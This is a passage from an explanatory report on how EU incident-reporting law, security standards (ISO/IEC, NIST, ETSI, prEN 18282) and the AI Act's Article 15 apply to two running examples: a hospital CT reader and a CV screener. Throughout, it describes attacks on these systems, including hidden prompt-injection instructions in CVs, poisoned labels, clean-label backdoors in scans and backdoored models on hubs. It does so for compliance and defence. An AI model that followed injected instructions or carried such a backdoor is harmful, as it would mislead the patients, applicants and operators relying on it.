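| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
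| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in the sectors it covers, mostly medium-sized or larger | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a notification; a final report one month after that |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data | A security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
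| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident that affects the product's security | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a notification; a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident |

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the deadlines for the Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices. These deadlines have applied since 11 September 2026.

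In the hospital example, NIS2 and the GDPR clearly apply. The intruder damaged the integrity of data that doctors use for diagnosis, and patients could suffer considerable harm. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration, so the hospital has to report even if the intruder copied no scans. It must also tell the patients, and their doctors will want to tell them much sooner than any law requires.

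Article 73 of the AI Act probably does not apply, although a missed cancer is serious harm to health. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports under the article to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Protecting personal data is a fundamental right, but Article 73 concerns breaches that an AI system leads to, and here the breach came first and misled the system. The article might have applied if the CT reader had started to miss tumours mainly in women, since that could be discrimination.

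Harm to health from a medical device falls under the Medical Devices Regulation, which gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if a patient dies or unexpectedly deteriorates. If the hospital's call on 6 November made the manufacturer aware of such an incident, it would have until 21 November to report it, or 16 November under the shorter deadline. But this may not be an incident under that law either, because the CT reader correctly analysed the file it received. The definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer, so the duty to report may depend on whether the instructions warned about unprotected connections.

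The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so it does not apply to the CT reader. It could apply to another product that the intruder exploited, such as a network router. The router's manufacturer would then have to report the attack within 24 hours of learning about it, long before the CT reader's manufacturer has to report.

By contrast, an applicant who uses a hidden instruction to move up the CV screener's ranking has harmed nobody's health and altered only their own CV, so neither Article 73 nor the GDPR is likely to require a report. The Cyber Resilience Act might require one if the vendor sells the screener as software that employers install, since the law generally does not cover services that run only in a browser. The vendor could then have 24 hours to report an actively exploited vulnerability, but only if susceptibility to hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability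 and the applicant counts as a malicious actor. Both points are debatable.

A planted document that makes the CV screener reject people with gaps in their employment is more serious, because it could put women at a disadvantage across thousands of applications and so breach EU equality law. The vendor would then have to report under Article 73 within 15 days, once it has established that a link between the screener and the breach is reasonably likely.

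### Late guidance and a reporting point that does not exist yet

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the article begins to apply. That is formally correct, because the July amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027 for the CV screener, and August 2028 for the CT reader, there is arguably no "high-risk" system for anyone to report on.

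The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its summary *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published it. The draft discusses how Article 73 relates to other reporting laws, the question hospitals and manufacturers most need answered.

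A separate proposal would let organisations report an incident once, through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, not the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, the entry point would cover NIS2, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and three other laws. The Commission also proposed to extend the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and to require reports to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

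None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but they still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament. ENISA's existing platform accepts only reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Taylor Wessing's list does not include the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers to add it. Without that change, the hospital could combine its NIS2 and GDPR reports but would still notify the market surveillance authority separately under the AI Act. Any report by the CT reader's manufacturer under medical device law would also remain separate.

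## How much does existing information-security practice already cover?

Hospitals and software companies already protect patient records and source code. Many of their controls also work for training data and models, though organisations have to extend some of them first. Some harmful data still gets through because it comes from an authorised person in the correct format.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 management system is

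ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its current European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), sets requirements for an information security management system. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information.

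The CT reader's manufacturer would first decide which parts of the company the system covers. It would then list the risks, such as a labeller marking tumour scans as healthy, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and choose controls. Annex A of the standard lists 93 controls, according to DQS's *ISO 27001 Annex A*. The manufacturer would compare its choices with this list to check for any it has overlooked, then record in a statement of applicability which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. Audits and management reviews would then check whether the controls work, and an outside body could certify the whole system.

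An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may reveal little about a particular AI product. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) point out that compliance with the standard applies to an organisation, whereas the right security measures depend on the individual system. A vendor's certificate might cover its offices and customer database but not the team that trains its CV screener, so an employer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

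### Familiar controls applied to AI data

| Control in Annex A | What it usually covers | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory (5.9) | Computers, software, databases | Datasets, labels, models and prompts, and which model came from which data |
| Access control (5.15) | Staff accounts | Accounts of training programs and other automated processes |
| Supplier security (5.19 to 5.23) | Cloud and software companies | Labelling firms, data suppliers and model publishers |
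| Configuration and change management (8.9 and 8.32) | Code and server settings | Labels, training settings and system prompts |
| Backup (8.13) | Files and databases | Each released model with its data, settings and test results |
| Logging (8.15) | Sign-ins and file access | The model version, a hash of the input and the output |
| Cryptography (8.24) | Stored files and network traffic | Signatures on datasets and models |

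Access control needs the least adaptation, because the usual database controls also work for a database of scans. But training programs also read and write data unattended. In an outline of guidance on predictive AI, the US standards institute NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline its own account, with access only to specific datasets.

Change management needs more work, because a company that treats labels and prompts as content may let one person change them alone. ETSI recommends logging changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. NIST's outline also extends the analysis of planned changes to their effect on the model's behaviour, because a minor configuration change can alter that behaviour significantly.

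Supplier controls work best when the organisation has a contract with the supplier, but a vendor that downloads a model from a hub may not have one. If a component is poorly documented or secured, ETSI requires the organisation that uses it to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other protections. Organisations must also repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use.

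Ordinary backups may not go back far enough to undo poisoning. If a company keeps daily copies for 90 days and someone began altering training labels six months ago, every copy contains altered labels. ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, but does not require it.

### Integrity, input validation and provenance in NIST's catalogue

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US government agencies must use and many companies use voluntarily. Three of its controls are especially relevant to manipulated data.

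SI-7 requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information it specifies, and to decide how to respond to those changes. The control's wording, which The Art of Service's *SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* reproduces, leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, so the CT reader's manufacturer could list its scans, labels and model weights. SI-10 requires checks that inputs are valid, for example that a number lies within the expected range. SR-4 requires a record of the provenance of systems, their components and associated data.

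NIST's standard set of controls for "moderate impact" systems includes SI-7 and SI-10 but not SR-4, so an organisation can implement the whole set without recording where its training data came from.

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select controls for a type of system and explain how to apply them. In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate-impact controls in place. One of the outline's two examples is a system that screens CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later interviews and hires. NIST proposes dozens of controls, including SI-7, SI-10 and SR-4, but so far lists them only by title. It also asks reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

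Some of the proposed controls fit the CV example badly. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A hospital can limit its CT reader to scans from its own scanners, but an employer can only restrict the format of CVs, since it does not know which applicants to trust. The outline also recommends searching incoming data for system commands, much as one would for SQL injection. That may catch system commands, but an instruction to a language model is ordinary text, with no fixed syntax for a filter to recognise. NIST plans a separate volume on generative AI, which will have to cover this problem.

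NIST intended to publish the first drafts for comment by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists no draft after the January outline. (The new name follows an executive order of September 2026 that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

### Which attacks do existing controls cover?

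| What happens | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels in the manufacturer's database | Covered | Access control makes this harder, and hashes reveal the change |
| Someone alters a scan between the scanner and the archive | Covered | Encryption and signatures protect scans like any other file |
| Ransomware destroys the training data | Covered | The manufacturer can restore a backup |
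| A labeller with permission to edit falsifies labels | Covered if extended | A second person must approve changes to labels as well as code |
| Someone replaces a model on a hub | Covered if extended | The vendor must check signatures on models as well as on software |
| An applicant hides text in a CV | Covered if extended | Input checks must compare the extracted text with the displayed page |
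| An applicant writes a visible sentence that sways the screener | Not covered | The file is valid, and the applicant may write what they like |
| A hospital supplies altered scans with correct labels that plant a backdoor | Not covered | If the hospital signed them after the change, every check succeeds |
| A patient submits a photograph of a mole with a misleading pixel pattern | Not covered | Every pixel is within the normal range |
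| A publisher signs a model that contains a backdoor | Not covered | The signature is genuine |

"Covered" here means that a suitable control exists, and organisations don't always use it properly.

### Why an authorised record can still do harm

Most integrity controls examine each record by itself, checking who wrote it, whether anyone has changed it since and whether its format is correct. These checks cannot reveal how the record will affect a model trained on it, because that also depends on the other training data and the training procedure.

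In the crude CV screener example, eight past applicants are rated 6. Suppose a recruiter adds a ninth CV with a rating of 10. If the CV is ordinary, the average rises to about 6.4, and every applicant's score goes up a little. If it contains the unusual phrase from the earlier example, it can plant a backdoor instead. Neither SI-7 nor SI-10 distinguishes between the two cases, because in both the recruiter is authorised to enter ratings and the rating is within the permitted range.

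An organisation could try to measure the effect directly. With T for the training procedure and D for the rest of the data, the effect of a record r is the difference between

T(D with r) and T(D).

Measuring the effect of removing each of 100,000 scans individually would take 100,000 extra training runs, although researchers have approximations that need less computation. Even the exact calculation could miss records that cause harm as a group. If 250 poisoned documents create a backdoor, 249 would almost certainly create it too, so removing any one of them would make hardly any difference.

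Inputs present a similar problem. A harmless spot can have the same brightness and roundness as the altered one that the toy CT reader failed to mark. Without a signature or an earlier copy to reveal the change, a rule that rejected the altered scan would also reject scans from healthy patients.

### ETSI's 13 principles and the data custodian

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, its baseline standard for AI security, on 8 December 2025. It is a more direct attempt than ISO/IEC 27001 to apply security practice to AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

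| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
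| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

A security officer would recognise most of these principles, and the provisions under them contain the AI-specific detail. For instance, developers must manage the risk from functions that the system does not need. If a CV screener uses a model that also reads images, an applicant could also put an instruction in an image, so the vendor might switch image reading off. Organisations must also repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback, as an employer does when it retrains its screener on the people it hired.

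ETSI separates developers from system operators, who deploy or maintain the system, and adds the role of data custodian. A data custodian is any business, organisation or individual that "controls data permissions and the integrity of data" that an AI system needs, or sets the policies for using that data. One system may have several custodians. For the CT reader, they might include each hospital that supplies scans and the manufacturer's data team. For the CV screener, one might be the manager who decides who can edit the store of job requirements.

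The AI Act has no equivalent to ETSI's custodian role, although someone at the provider has to decide who may change a label. The provider could name that person in the written data procedures that Article 17 requires. ETSI also gives the custodian some influence over design, because developers should verify that the system includes the security controls the custodian specified.

However, the data custodian's role is narrower than it sounds. Only the principles on awareness, assets and the supply chain list data custodians among those primarily responsible. The principle on documentation, which includes the provenance of training data, applies primarily to developers. Managing data permissions and integrity also doesn't cover how the data affects a model. The manager of a hospital archive can confirm that nobody changed a scan without authority, but would need a data scientist's help to judge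 how training on the scan might affect the CT reader.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090 add

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. It has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation can run the two together. The international edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), became a European standard in March 2026 without changes.

The most important addition is probably the AI system impact assessment, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. An ordinary security assessment might rate one altered scan as a minor incident because the hospital can restore the file, even though the alteration could lead to a missed cancer for the patient.

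ISO/IEC 42001 also has controls for data, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024) describes. An organisation must document how it acquires and selects data, define quality requirements and ensure that the data meets them, and have a process for recording provenance. The article suggests checking for data poisoning as part of quality control. However, the organisation sets its own quality requirements, so it could comply with a requirement that only limits the number of wrong labels, which would not detect a clean-label attack.

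ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026, deals with attacks more directly and offers guidance for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by a security consultancy, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion and prompt injection. It has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex matches attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets they affect.

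The consultancy criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. That is a serious gap for the CT reader's manufacturer, because a labeller who falsifies data may be an employee. The manufacturer's ISO/IEC 27001 system should already cover insiders, so replacing it with the new standard would be unwise.

### Is AI security a separate discipline?

Bezombes and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI is essentially software, so what applies to software can apply to AI, with some guidance. They considered data poisoning a form of data manipulation that existing quality-assurance standards can at least partly address, even though those standards never mention poisoning.

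Several of the attacks described earlier support this view. Mirsky and colleagues accessed the hospital's scans through an unencrypted connection, and web developers have known for years that expired domains are a weakness. Security teams also have long experience with hostile files from people who are allowed to send them, such as a customer's document with a malicious macro (a small program inside the file).

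The comparison is limited because an analyst can run the macro on an isolated computer and watch what it does, while a poisoned scan does nothing until a model is trained on it along with thousands of others. Even then, its effect may stay hidden until someone uses the trigger.

Bezombes and colleagues listed several other limits. Some models are opaque, which makes software quality assurance harder to apply, and existing standards hardly addressed the traceability of data and AI components. Machine-learning models also make mistakes without being attacked, so it is difficult to tell whether an attack caused a particular failure. They added that research on poisoning and adversarial examples was not mature enough for complete standards.

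Later documents take a middle position. ETSI calls AI security a subset of cybersecurity, but says AI needs its own standard because of its "distinct differences compared to traditional software". It also warns that AI systems will remain at higher risk despite the controls. NIST starts from its existing catalogue of controls but leaves open whether to add new ones. In its summary of ISO/IEC 27090, quoted by ISO27001security, ISO says that established cybersecurity practices "remain essential". That standard was still at a preparatory stage in 2023. Organisations now have guidance that Bezombes and colleagues found missing, although it does not solve the technical problems.

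Existing information-security practice seems to cover how most attackers get access to data much better than what the data then does to a model. An AI security team with no authority over the hospital network could not have secured the connection to the archive, and a conventional security team would probably not recognise 250 poisoned documents in a training set. The manufacturer of a CT reader therefore probably needs a single security programme that includes data scientists with the time and authority to investigate how data affects the model.

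### Preventive duties in NIS2, the GDPR and DORA

Many organisations must protect the integrity of data whether or not the AI Act applies. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires those in its scope, such as large hospitals, to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. These must cover at least ten areas, including backup, supply-chain security, cryptography, access control and asset management.

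The British Standards Institution's *NIS2 to ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping Tool* matches these areas to Annex A controls. It includes most of the controls in the earlier table, but not the general control on change management (8.32). A hospital that used the tool as a checklist could overlook who approves changes to a model or its data. ENISA has published more detailed guidance with a similar mapping, but for cloud providers and other digital services, not hospitals. It may be useful to the company that hosts the CV screener.

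Article 32 of the GDPR applies to organisations of any size that handle personal data, so it covers an employer that is too small for NIS2. It requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ongoing integrity of processing systems and regular testing of the security measures. The article protects a patient's scan in the hospital archive, but not a copy that the hospital has fully anonymised for the CT reader's manufacturer, even though tampering with that copy could harm future patients.

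In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and takes the place of NIS2's security duties for the firms it covers. Article 9 requires them to maintain high standards of availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality for data, whether stored, in use or in transit. It also requires controlled procedures for changes to their computer systems. If a bank uses AI to assess borrowers' creditworthiness, retraining the model should presumably go through those procedures. (The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products instead of organisations, and Taylor Wessing (2025) uses recruiting software as an example.)

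None of these three provisions mentions how data affects what a model learns. But NIS2 and the GDPR both require organisations to take the state of the art into account, and NIS2 also refers to relevant international standards. Now that ISO/IEC 27090 describes data poisoning and prompt injection, a hospital will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about these attacks.

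## Can meeting a security law or standard count as meeting Article 15?

Meeting a security law or standard can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the parts on accuracy or robustness. Normally the provider has to prove that its system complies. But if the AI Act attaches a "presumption of conformity" to a document, an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it. Many of the security documents that vendors show their customers don't carry this presumption.

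| What the provider has | Effect on the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 |
|---|---|
| A declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act that meets the conditions of its Article 12(1) | The system counts as compliant |
| A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference is in the EU's Official Journal | Presumption, as far as the certificate covers the requirements |
| Compliance with a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal | Presumption, as far as the standard covers the requirements |
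| Compliance with the draft standard prEN 18282 | None yet |
| An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or compliance with ETSI EN 304 223 | None, though both are useful evidence |

### The Cyber Resilience Act route

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its Article 12(1), a high-risk AI system covered by both this law and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II. The manufacturer must also demonstrate in the EU declaration of conformity that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

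In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to the AI Act, Article 42(3), that refers to these conditions. According to recital 19 of the amendment, they wanted to make the existing rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact, so the new paragraph gives providers nothing new.

The condition about the declaration means that a manufacturer still has to work out what level of protection Article 15 requires for its own system and gather evidence to demonstrate it. The route mainly saves paperwork, because one risk assessment and one technical file can cover both laws. A declaration of conformity is usually a short formal statement, so the evidence has to be in the technical file.

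According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* page, the risk assessment should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", and any relevant risks to fundamental rights. An ordinary product assessment might leave out fundamental rights. The planted document about gaps in employment, for example, could lead to discrimination without stopping the CV screener or exposing any data.

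Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act and recital 77 of the AI Act do not change the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. If a CV screener gives the same CV 80 points in one layout and 60 in another without anyone attacking it, a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act does not address the problem. The vendor still has to show that the system is accurate and consistent enough. The vendor must also show separately that it meets the requirements on feedback loops in Article 15(4) and on training data quality in Article 10.

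### What Annex I protects

Annex I expressly requires a product to protect the integrity of the data it stores, transmits or otherwise processes, and of commands, programs and configuration, against any manipulation or modification "not authorised by the user". The product must also report corruption. Other requirements cover access control, limiting the attack surface, reducing the impact of incidents and logging changes to data. All of these requirements apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant.

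When an employer installs a CV screener, the employer is the user. The integrity requirement clearly applies if an intruder edits the job requirements, alters a stored CV or rewrites the system prompt. It fits a hidden command in a CV less well, because the CV arrives as the applicant wrote it and the stored prompt is unchanged. A language model processes instructions and data in a single sequence, so one could reasonably argue that the applicant manipulated the "commands" it receives, although the lawmakers were probably thinking of commands to devices such as door locks.

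The annex also requires that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, which causes the opposite problem. Developers know that language models may follow instructions in the documents they read, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fully prevent this. A literal reading might therefore keep every CV screener based on a language model off the market. Since the requirement depends on the risk assessment, a more sensible reading is that the vendor must limit what an injected instruction can achieve and document the remaining risk.

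The integrity requirement does not seem to cover training data, because the labels on a vendor's server are not data that the finished product stores or processes. Annex I begins with a general duty to design, develop and produce products with security appropriate to the risks, which is broad enough to cover the training process. But a vendor working through the detailed requirements one by one could easily miss poisoning. Part II also requires a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the product's components, but that requirement does not mention data sets either.

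### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover the two examples?

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the CT reader, because its Article 2(2) excludes products to which the Medical Devices Regulation applies. The manufacturer cannot opt in, since Article 42(3) of the AI Act applies only to systems within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer can still follow standards written for the Cyber Resilience Act as good practice, but doing so won't give it a legal advantage under Article 15.

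The Cyber Resilience Act has no similar exclusion for online services. Most fall outside it because it regulates products and any remote data processing those products need. According to Recital 11, remote processing counts if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. Cloud services with no such product fall under the NIS2 Directive instead, if the provider is at least medium-sized.

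A CV screener that the employer installs is therefore a product, while one that runs entirely in a browser probably is not. The recital gives the example of a mobile app that relies on the manufacturer's own database. So a vendor that adds a phone app for recruiters to its browser service may bring the app and the supporting service under the Cyber Resilience Act, and can then use the Article 12 route. Tying the rule to products has the odd result that a phone app can change how a vendor may prove that its model withstands manipulation.

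Many CV screeners probably send each application to a language model run by another company. Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the model, which is the part a hidden command would mislead, might fall outside the product the vendor assesses under that Act. To meet the condition about the declaration, the vendor would still have to test the whole screener, including the outside model, much as it would under the AI Act alone.

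An employer that builds a screener only for its own use is not supplying a product on the market, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply. The employer is still a provider under the AI Act and has to meet Article 15 directly.

The AI Act's duties for CV screeners begin on 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply on 11 December. A vendor that launches a new screener between those dates would be wise not to rely on the route.

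### What each provider must show directly

| | CT reader | CV screener installed by the employer | CV screener used only in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does not apply | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| Accuracy and robustness | Show directly | Show directly | Show directly |
| Cybersecurity | Show directly | Show directly, or through the declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act | Show directly |
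| Who checks before sale | An independent assessor, called a notified body | The vendor itself | The vendor itself |

For the CT reader, the amended Article 43(3) makes the requirements of Article 15 part of the assessment under medical device law. A notified body that already assesses medical devices can assess the system against those requirements if its national authority has checked that it is competent to do so. The body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, within 18 months of the July amendment.

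The CV screener's vendor carries out its own assessment, because the AI Act requires no outside assessor for recruitment systems. An installed screener can also use the Cyber Resilience Act route without an outside check, because Article 12(2) of that law generally applies the AI Act's procedure to the cybersecurity requirements as well. Exceptions apply to products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as password managers. The CT reader gets an outside check but cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act route.

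### Certificates and equivalent laws

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, "in so far as" the certificate covers them. For some lower-risk products, a certification scheme may let the manufacturer issue its own statement of conformity, which has the same effect.

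The scheme's reference must be in the Official Journal, so a certificate from a private company does not count. The first EU scheme, EUCC, covers IT products such as chips and smart cards. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no scheme for AI systems. If a vendor had its CV screener certified under a general scheme that tested access control and encryption, the presumption would cover those points but not poisoning or prompt injection.

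The CT reader's manufacturer may benefit more from the Commission's new power to limit some of the AI Act's duties for products covered by other safety laws. Under Article 2(13), the other law must provide equivalent protection, and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art in information security and to specify the IT security measures it needs to run safely. The Commission could reasonably conclude that these requirements match the conventional security part of Article 15(5). That conclusion would be harder to justify for AI-specific attacks, because the regulation dates from 2017 and mentions neither poisoned training data nor adversarial examples. By 1 August 2027, the Commission should publish guidelines on how manufacturers can fit the AI Act's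 requirements into the risk and quality management they already do under other laws.

### How the draft standard works

The draft standard prEN 18282 is the most direct attempt to turn Article 15(5) into work that a provider can carry out and an assessor can check. CEN-CENELEC wrote it at the Commission's request and released it in May 2026. It takes a provider through a fixed sequence of steps, which might look like this for the CT reader:

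| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Determine the circumstances | Forty hospitals use the product, and the assets to protect include the labelled scans and the model's parameters |
| Identify vulnerabilities | Tiny pixel changes can alter the model's answer, and some training scans came from a public collection |
| Identify threats | A labeller falsifies labels, or someone plants altered scans in the public collection |
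| Determine the risks | The manufacturer estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, and decides which risks it can accept |
| Select measures | A second person reads a sample of the labels, and the manufacturer trains the model on altered scans |
| Test and document | The manufacturer tries the attacks on its own product and records the results |

The results of a risk assessment depend on whose harm the provider counts. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as potential "loss or disruption" and adds a note about harm to an organisation. A manufacturer that considered only its own losses might rank the theft of its model above an attack that erases a tumour from a scan. The draft also reproduces the AI Act's definition of risk, which refers to harm in general, and its introduction mentions health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider should use that broader meaning for Article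 15, because the aim is to protect patients and applicants.

For each of the five threats in Article 15(5), the draft has a separate clause on each of the article's five kinds of measure, from prevention to control. Its definitions settle some points that the article leaves open. For example, a "control" is a technical or organisational measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. Unlike Article 15(5), the draft's scope clause covers both technical and organisational measures, so it would include a rule that two people must approve every change to a training label.

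The draft is less clear about who counts as an attacker. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties" and its definition of cybersecurity to "malicious third parties", the same mismatch as between Article 15(5) and recital 76. Neither phrase makes clear whether insiders count.

The draft covers prompt injection in less detail than the five named threats. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its only clause on threats to generative AI is about a page long and lacks the five-part structure. For the CV screener, that clause matters more than most of the rest of the draft. The clauses on adversarial attacks may not help much, because the draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", which describes a few altered pixels better than a paragraph of hidden text.

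### Tests and justified alternatives

The draft requires separate tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, breaches of confidentiality and exploitation of the model, as well as combined tests by a "red team" that plays the attacker. It also has a clause on which life-cycle events trigger new tests. For adversarial tests, the provider must identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and state what it assumes the attacker knows. A CV screener might resist manipulation by applicants who have read only the job advertisement, but not by someone who can practise on a copy of the model.

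A provider also has to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose the CV screener's vendor tries 300 hidden instructions and none of them changes the ranking. If such attacks really succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The vendor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1% for attacks like the ones it tried. The result is little evidence of what would happen if an applicant found a new kind of instruction. The clause on acceptance criteria fills less than a page, so it can hardly set thresholds for products as different as a CT reader and a CV screener. Providers will probably have to choose and defend their own.

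If a technique is "not reasonably attainable" for a particular system, the draft lets the provider use other measures, as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible, because a vendor that downloads a finished language model cannot repeat its original training with a more robust method. It might instead limit what the model can do and test it more often.

A notified body will read the justification in the CT reader's documentation before the product goes on sale, but nobody outside the vendor has to read the CV screener's. If the final standard keeps this rule and the Commission gives the standard legal effect, a vendor might claim the presumption based partly on reasons that only its own staff have examined. An authority could still decide later that the reasons were weak and that the vendor therefore had not followed the standard.

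The draft does not cover conventional IT security, although CEN-CENELEC stress that it remains necessary. A CT reader could satisfy every clause of the draft and still receive scans over an unencrypted connection like the one Mirsky and colleagues found. The manufacturer needs other evidence for that part of Article 15, probably from its work under medical device law. The vendor of an installed CV screener could combine the new standard with its work under the Cyber Resilience Act, since the two largely cover different weaknesses.

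### Where the draft stands

National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft during its public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026) lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry and 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. In Germany, DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the standard as under development in July. As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome.

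If the enquiry on prEN 18282 has a positive outcome, the standard could be published quite quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry and defers comments from the enquiry to the next version. If this procedure applies to prEN 18282, the first edition may still use "data poisoning" in two senses and describe attackers in two ways, even if reviewers objected to both.

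Once the standard is published, it will create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission lists its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission may refuse if the standard does not satisfy its request. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to the AI Act's requirements, and any presumption will be limited to the requirements the standard covers. The Commission can also write "common specifications" with the same legal effect if the standards bodies miss their deadlines or deliver an inadequate standard.

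A provider will need several standards in any case. Portail Qualité lists separate drafts on data quality, risk management and evaluating computer vision systems, which would be relevant to the CT reader's accuracy. A technical report will explain how they fit together, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

The development of these standards is itself controversial. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access is also a problem for small companies, because the German edition of the cybersecurity draft costs at least €149.80 and a vendor would need to buy several such documents to see what the law will require in practice.

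### Can a secure product contain a model that is easy to mislead?

A critic could object that the Cyber Resilience Act's Article 12 route lets good product security hide a model that is easy to manipulate. A vendor of a CV screener might encrypt stored CVs, sign its software updates, control who can edit the job requirements and fix reported flaws promptly. The screener might then satisfy most of that Act's Annex I, but an applicant might still be able to move up several places by adding one sentence to a CV, as in the experiments by Baxi and colleagues.

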